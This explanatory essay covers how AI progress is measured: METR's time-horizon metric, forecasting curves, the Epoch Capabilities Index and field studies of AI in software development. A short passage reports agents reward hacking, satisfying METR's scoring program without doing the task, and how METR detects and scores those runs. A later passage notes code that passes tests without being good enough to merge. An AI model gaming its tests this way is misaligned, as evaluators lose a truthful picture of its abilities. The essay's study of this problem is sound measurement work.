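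One reason for the failure is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3 per cent of the time.

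The model can still fit the data if each task has its own failure rate. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 20 minutes for a certain agent, and the other half had a half-life of ten hours, the agent's 50 per cent horizon across all the tasks would be about 73 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 14 minutes. The ratio between them would be more than five, much like GPT-5's. But this version no longer predicts a fixed ratio, because the right mixture of tasks can produce any ratio above three.

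Mistakes also aren't always fatal, though the simple model assumes they are. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs and found that in 12 of 31, GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, and gave up too early in about half of the others. Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which models that answered without reasoning beforehand made more errors per step once they had made some, while the Chinese model Qwen3, in its reasoning mode, was still fairly steady at the hundredth turn.

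The four models also illustrate Marcus's complaint. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon tripled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes. Most of the gain in the 50 per cent horizon came from long tasks that the agent completed some of the time. Three models from a single year can't overturn a longer trend, and METR still describes the growth of the two horizons as very similar. But the 80 per cent horizon was more useful for deciding which work to hand over without checking it, and even at 27 minutes the agent failed one task in five.

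### What happens at the top of the suite

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, only weeks after the suite's release. When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

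Marcus replies that the suite still has plenty of room if the required success rate is 80 or 95 per cent. He's right about 80 per cent, at least for 2025 models, whose 80 per cent horizons were well within the range of task lengths. Higher success rates are harder to measure because METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time reliably. Broken tasks that no agent can pass would also distort these measurements more. If 2 per cent of short tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could not reach 99 per cent on them.

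Cheating makes the long end of the scale even less certain. An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs by keyword, with language models and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding how to score them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Counting cheating runs as failures lowers the estimate, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out usually gives a value in between.

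The spread is so wide because, on a flat curve, small differences in success rate produce large differences in horizon length. If Sol's curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's, with a β of 0.6, raising its success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50 to 75 per cent would raise its horizon from 11 hours to about 70. A success rate of 87 per cent would put the horizon at around 270 hours. Both of these longer horizons are also far beyond 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its suite, so they depend on the shape of the curve where there are hardly any tasks to check it.

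METR published its most recent results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work that matters for speeding up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others have no single right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

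The difference can be large, as two of the judgement tasks show. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this, because it works best when a program can check the answer, and a program could check every answer in METR's original suite. Automatic checking made the suite practical to run, but it also made the suite resemble the tasks on which companies can train their models most effectively.

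Longer tasks can test more capable models, but they also make the results depend more on estimates of how long people take. Few people will spend several weeks on a test problem so that METR can time them, and a good average requires several successful attempts at each task.

### Different tasks and different people

A time horizon depends on whose working times are used to measure the tasks. METR's testers start without any knowledge of the project, as a new employee or freelancer would. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. If the same ratios applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would equal roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the code well.

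Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks contrived, and the human sample very small and biased towards METR's peers. His first criticism draws on limits that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other people or agents, and they rarely require careful use of a scarce resource or penalize a mistake.

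These are good reasons not to take "12 hours" literally, but they are weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If all the human times were five times too long, correcting them would shrink every horizon fivefold but leave the doubling time the same. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or its environment changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messiest tasks in the suite were tidier than most jobs, so this doesn't rule out a slower trend in real software work.

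The slope does change if the timing errors depend on the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. The SWE-bench times are estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are particularly low for easy bugs. That would make the horizons of early models, which could fix only easy bugs, look too short, and progress since then look faster than it was.

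METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison beyond software to areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The data were weaker because many benchmarks lacked detailed timings. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Even within AI research, a company's own work can give a lower figure than the public suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

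### Horizons without written reasoning

METR's agents can write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that have to answer directly, which shows how much a model can work out internally, where nobody can read its reasoning.

The horizons are much shorter, and until recently they grew more slowly. Think Fast, a suite of such tests, found a doubling time close to a year across models from 2019 to April 2026. It gave a median forecast that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it forecast 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

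GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, seems to have reached that level already. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers put its horizon without chain of thought (CoT) at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar 30 minutes using only mathematics. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of references or solving visual puzzles.

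In 31 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, the model has to answer in a single forward pass, meaning one run through its network. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37, compared with four for GPT-5.5. With so few hard questions left, the fitted curve no longer gives a precise estimate of Astra's horizon, and the full range is eight minutes to an hour.

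## Whether the measured trend is exponential

An exponential curve fits METR's measurements well, but so do other curves that give very different forecasts. The measurements are least precise for the newest models, where a change in the trend would appear first.

### Three curves that start out alike

Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon today. On an exponential curve, that horizon doubles every seven months indefinitely. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts at almost the same rate but levels off at a ceiling, here 32 hours. On a faster-than-exponential curve, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

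| Time elapsed | S-shaped | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 2 years | 8.3 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 years | 17 hours | 35 hours | 116 hours |
| 4 years | 25 hours | 116 hours | 2,000 hours |

Even after two years, the highest and lowest of the three curves differ by slightly less than a factor of two. METR (2026) reports error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider ones for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Data that noisy couldn't distinguish the curves until the third year.

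A sigmoid is especially hard to recognise early. Its growth speeds up until the inflection point, at half its ceiling, and then slows. An exponential that matches the early part of the curve is only 12.5 per cent too high three doublings before that point, and double the sigmoid's value at that point. The gap therefore exceeds METR's usual error only after the series has passed half its ceiling.

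In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted METR's newer data equally well. The straight line, which means exponential growth, predicts that the horizon will pass 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. The quadratic predicts that this will happen between July 2028 and March 2032. Each range assumes its curve is correct, so neither covers the full uncertainty.

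### The case that growth is already slowing

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that a plateau is as plausible as continued doubling. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, before the paper was published. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

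The two teams weighted errors differently. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves, so a five-minute error counts as much for GPT-2 as for GPT-5, even though five minutes is 150 times GPT-2's horizon. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, whose horizons rose roughly linearly, much like the middle of a sigmoid.

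Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. METR didn't fit its exponential to minimize that error, and a logarithmic scale suits these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length.

Later measurements allow a direct test of the sigmoid, whose ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point in early June. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 137 minutes in August. The curve's height at the inflection point should lie between these, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, exceeded that with a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes. On the newer suite, where GPT-5's horizon is about 1.6 times as long, the equivalent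 ceiling would be five to seven hours. METR has since measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include the ceiling, but the two results together make a plateau at that height very unlikely.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts:

*h* = γ₁ × *b* × (1 + γ₂ × *r*)

Here *h* is the horizon, *b* is the base model's capability, and *r* is the contribution of training a model to reason at length before it answers, which is zero for models without that training. The two γs are constants, and *b* and *r* each follow their own sigmoid. On this account, base models were levelling off when reasoning training was introduced, and the gains from that training kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Once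 the gains from reasoning level off, the total does too, unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

They support the idea with a theorem about a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component passes its inflection point, and stops growing after the last. But its percentage growth rate can only fall, so the theorem doesn't explain why the growth of METR's horizons sped up in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce the speed-up because its reasoning term switches on in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model.

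The two-part model is harder to test than the simple sigmoid. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and by May METR had already stopped trusting estimates above 16 hours. Both forecasts seem to have been too low for early 2026. Extending GPT-5's horizon on the newer suite at one doubling every seven months gives about six and a half hours for February, roughly half the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. The best evidence from after July is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was still rising in November. Ge and colleagues could attribute that to a new breakthrough, since they leave open whether one will come, but a model that allows for unpredicted breakthroughs can't predict when growth will stop.

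### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Their first statistical model converts human time into difficulty using a flexible rising curve called a spline. Their second also allows each task's difficulty to differ from what its length and its family of similar tasks would predict.

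The second model also allows for the tendency of an agent's repeated runs on the same task to have the same outcome. If runs were independent, about 60 per cent of these sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the same number of independent runs would.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the two statistical models by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the hidden results. Both were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, although for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

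The new method's spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one, so a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. The method substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's 95 per cent intervals, which don't account for possible error in METR's assumption about difficulty. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes recent horizons.

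Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans is still a good predictor of its difficulty for AI, but it is a poor one within the flat region. For 29 per cent of tasks, METR had no usable timings, so the "human time" is an expert's estimate.

The second model also assigns each AI model a single ability score. Raising this score by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. After rescaling, the scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the second model's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on METR's tasks better than it measures task length.

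Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and the match suggests that the line isn't just an artefact of measuring tasks in minutes. But the line could bend for reasons that have little to do with AI progress. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If difficulty were flat again between one week and one month, a small gain in ability would raise horizons from a week to a month, whereas a steep rise in difficulty would make progress seem to stall.

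### The break in 2024

METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Choosing between these estimates requires deciding whether something changed in 2024 and whether the change will last.

Epoch AI found a similar change in its own index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. It measures growth in the logarithm of the horizon, so steady doubling does not count as acceleration. A 40 per cent acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, which is much longer than METR's estimate of 89 days.

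The obvious explanation is reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the frontier of the index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. This fits Ge and colleagues' view that progress in base models is slowing. The comparison isn't conclusive, because companies now turn their best base models into reasoning models and may not release them in any other form. The break in the index also came five months before the first reasoning model, so either its date is imprecise or something else contributed.

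If reasoning was a one-time improvement, it could have raised the trend without making it permanently steeper. *METR Time Horizons* works through this case. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce nearly seven doublings, instead of about three and a half at the old seven-month rate. If growth then returns to the old rate, horizons stay about ten times longer than they would have been, which is a lead of two years. If the acceleration lasts, that ratio grows by another factor of ten every two years. The two cases look identical on the chart until the pace changes.

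Some evidence suggests a one-time improvement. A reader commenting on the post observed that 80 per cent horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd likewise places Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the recent trend at 50 per cent success, but on or slightly below it at 80 per cent.

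By November 2026, the Epoch index had not shown the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected in 2026 or 2027. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the index. A line rising 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1 would reach about 169, so the new model was roughly four months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is "just one data point".

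Forecasts depend more on the trend's start date than on most technical refinements. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extended both trends to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. The horizon reaches that length by the end of 2027 if it keeps doubling every four months, as it has since 2024, and by the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven months. Requiring 80 per cent success delays the first date by a few months and the second by about a year.

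### Why growth might become faster than exponential

Todd reports a common argument for a steeper curve. An agent that can finish a task lasting several weeks has learned to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. Tasks lasting several months need much the same skills, so the later doublings should be easier than the earlier ones.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.1 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. If the error rate falls from 1 per cent by 0.1 percentage points a month, the number of steps doubles in five months and doubles again in another two and a half. After ten months the error rate reaches zero and the number of steps has no limit. If the error rate instead halves every five months, the number of steps doubles every five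 months and growth stays exponential. The argument for a steeper curve therefore depends on how the error rate falls, which the calculation alone doesn't show.

If AI agents eventually match people on tasks of every length, their horizon becomes infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. Agents could still be decades from matching people this way, and growth could stay exponential until shortly before they do.

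One reader of Todd's essay replied that a junior developer who can complete a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and guide a million-line software project over several years. Long projects may need judgement that short ones don't. The objection is strong because METR's suite contains no tasks that long, so agents' success on it can't show whether their skills carry over to such projects.

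Claude Mythos Preview was possible evidence of steeper growth, because it seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. But it was on trend according to outside estimates on Epoch AI's own scale. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the apparent jump were chance or an unusually large training run, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

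### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Epoch AI's index does not use the time humans take to complete tasks. Like Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using an S-shaped curve for each benchmark.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a site that republishes the scores. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds data, so old scores can change. For example, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, but the November newsletter gives 169.

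A single score can also hide differences that matter for software development. In Lee's analysis, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

In November, Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, Astra scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 but has only a 72 per cent probability of being more capable. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about one point on average.

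Within days, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raised a problem with perfect scores. On an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 per cent without reaching it, a perfect score corresponds to infinite capability. One remedy is to clip the score, replacing 100 per cent with a slightly lower number. But 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1 and 99.9 per cent means 999 to 1, so a small change in the replacement can have a large effect on the estimated capability. The choice of replacement matters more as perfect scores become more common.

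The highest scores on the index have risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, which neither proves nor disproves that capability is doubling at regular intervals. On any one benchmark's curve, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in those odds. The index is better suited to detecting whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, though that still depends on whether a point represents the same amount of capability at 130 as at 170.

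Each doubling of the 80 per cent task horizon corresponds to roughly five points on the index. This estimate comes from the growth rates of the index and the horizons, and assumes that the 80 per cent horizon doubles about as fast as the 50 per cent one. Before 2024, the index rose about 8 points a year and horizons doubled about every seven months, which gives 4.7 points per doubling. Since then, the index has risen 14 to 15 points a year and horizons have doubled every four months, which gives 4.7 to 5 points per doubling.

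The rule is too rough to replace a measurement. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which implies nearly five doublings. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon on the original suite was 25 minutes, so Claude Fable 5.2's would be about 12 hours. If a doubling took eight points instead, it would be a little over three hours. The slow growth of 80 per cent horizons during 2025 is a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

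### How quickly single benchmarks run out

On any one benchmark, scores follow an S-shaped curve even if the underlying capability rises steadily, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Epoch AI plots these curves for the benchmarks in its index, and models will saturate the benchmarks with the steepest curves soonest. If a benchmark's scores rise from 5 to 95 per cent over 20 index points, that rise takes about 17 months at the recent pace.

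FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted about that long. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98 per cent in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Between those dates, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone can't explain a change of that size.

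Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. It tests whether an agent can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent at the launch in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reported 63 per cent in September, using the foundation's standard software for running models.

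OpenAI advertises 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same test. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that score too, but with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The choice of software therefore changed the score by 37 percentage points on a single day. Anyone fitting a trend to a benchmark's record scores could easily mistake such a change for progress in the models.

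When scores on a test level off near 100 per cent, progress may be continuing as before, because the test has no harder questions left to measure it. An index can keep tracking progress only if someone keeps building harder benchmarks.

### Forecast errors in other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) studied how far such trends can be extended in older technologies, using data they collected on the cost and production of 62 technologies. For each past date, they forecast later costs using only earlier data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They tested six formulas, including a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

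Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was almost as good. Production tended to grow exponentially, which made the two laws nearly impossible to tell apart. AI forecasts have the same problem. While training compute grows 5× a year, a trend driven by time looks the same as one driven by compute. The two trends would diverge only if compute growth slowed.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of forecast errors and tested it on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so each year brings the average improvement plus a surprise that later years don't reverse. In the simplest version, the variance of the error is proportional to

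τ + τ²/*m*

where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term comes from the accumulation of future surprises. The second comes from uncertainty about the slope, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

Applying the formula to time horizons shows the cost of a late start date. Suppose that a typical year's surprise is half a doubling, a figure chosen only for illustration. The typical error, taken as one standard deviation, would then be:

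| Years ahead | Trend based on 7 years of data | Trend based on 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 2.0× | 2.6× |
| 5 | 2.8× | 4.3× |
| 10 | 5.5× | 15× |

These errors are small compared with the disagreement over the trend. After five years, doubling every four months gives a horizon 86 times as long as doubling every seven months. The formula assumes that the average rate of improvement never changes, so it leaves out the possibility that the rate changed in 2024 or will change in the next few years.

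## Experiments and field studies of AI in software development

Rising benchmark scores don't prove that developers finish more software with AI. A benchmark supplies a clear task and a way to check the answer, but developers also have to decide what to build, fit new code into existing code and satisfy the people who will maintain it. Researchers have studied this wider work through randomised trials, surveys, company records and activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code.

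### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result, from a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 with AI tools that are now far out of date. METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from their own open-source projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

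The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, tasks took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

Because the developers described each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of expected work when AI was allowed, so a study that measured output in lines of code could have reported a large gain from the same tasks.

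The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. They expected it to shorten their tasks by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still thought it had shortened them by 20 per cent. They forecast how long each task would take reasonably well, so their error was mostly about the effect of AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 per cent saving and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

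Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

The projects were also a hard setting for AI. On average, they were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Much of what the developers knew about the code was not written where an AI could read it. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might remove the slowdown even in this setting.

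METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

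Both follow-up confidence intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the estimates of AI's speedup are probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept this restriction.

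Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on eight of them and 90 per cent on the other two. AI saves 26 per cent of the time across all ten tasks, but the measured saving is only 10 per cent if the developer keeps the last two out of the trial.

Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

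METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, which would reduce selection bias in the tasks. But this would make recruitment even harder, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely.

METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. On average, they reported that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary. A question about value can cover benefits that a timed task misses, such as a useful tool that nobody would have built without AI.

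The answers still depend on people's guesses about how their work would have gone without AI. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's participants overestimated by the same factor, the true multiplier would be about 1.1 to 1.4. This only indicates how sensitive the result is to such errors, because people with another year's practice may judge better and value isn't the same as speed.

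### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review. If the project's maintainers approve it, they merge it into the main version of the code.

Passing the tests is only part of what maintainers require. Becker and colleagues described early results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents that worked alone on several of the projects in their trial. The agents often got the core function right but failed to meet all the requirements, typically because they left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the function works would count such an attempt as a success.

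METR later made the comparison on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. In a March 2026 note listed in its progress report, METR concluded that many of the pull requests that pass the benchmark's tests would not be good enough to merge.

Some faults reduce the value of AI's work more than others. An agent can add missing documentation after one more prompt, but a poor design can slow down every later change to the code. Maintainers also reject some human work, so the useful comparison is between AI's rejection rate and people's.

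The same gap could affect the trend in time horizons. If maintainers would accept half of the solutions that pass the tests, whatever the date or task length, horizons for mergeable code would be shorter but could still double at the same pace. If companies train models to pass tests without improving the rest of the code, horizons for mergeable code would grow more slowly than horizons for passing tests.

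### A company that tried to double its output

Company records can cover months of ordinary work, and nobody has to give up AI for the study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

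The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This is called a difference-in-differences design. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Only about 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use.

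The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The design assumes that, without AI, the output of adopters and their colleagues would have changed in the same way. Developers may also use AI more during productive months, so heavy use may partly result from high output. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the passage of time. This is hard to settle with data from one company where most people started using the tools in the same wave.

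There was little sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and output rose when individual developers began using AI but changed little when the target was announced. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, although He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

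The results help explain why METR's first trial had such a different outcome. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects that were ten years old on average. However, the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

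Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By April this came to about $19 per pull request, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time but more than ten times the cost in July. Few companies have conditions this favourable, with unlimited AI use and many new repositories, so He and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

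### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is only one step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect through the later steps, using the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and return a pull request.

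The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who hadn't, and measured the second developer's output from exactly one year earlier. This made it less likely that the comparison group was using the same tools without the researchers' knowledge. But any other change between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version of the software for others to use.

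| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The least active developers had the largest percentage gains. For the most active quarter, the effects of the three tools on commits add up to about 90 per cent, so total commits grew by less than 180 per cent.

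People also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by a lasting 23 per cent after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. Even if that whole rise came from busy developers choosing to adopt Docker, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 109 per cent gain from interactive agents.

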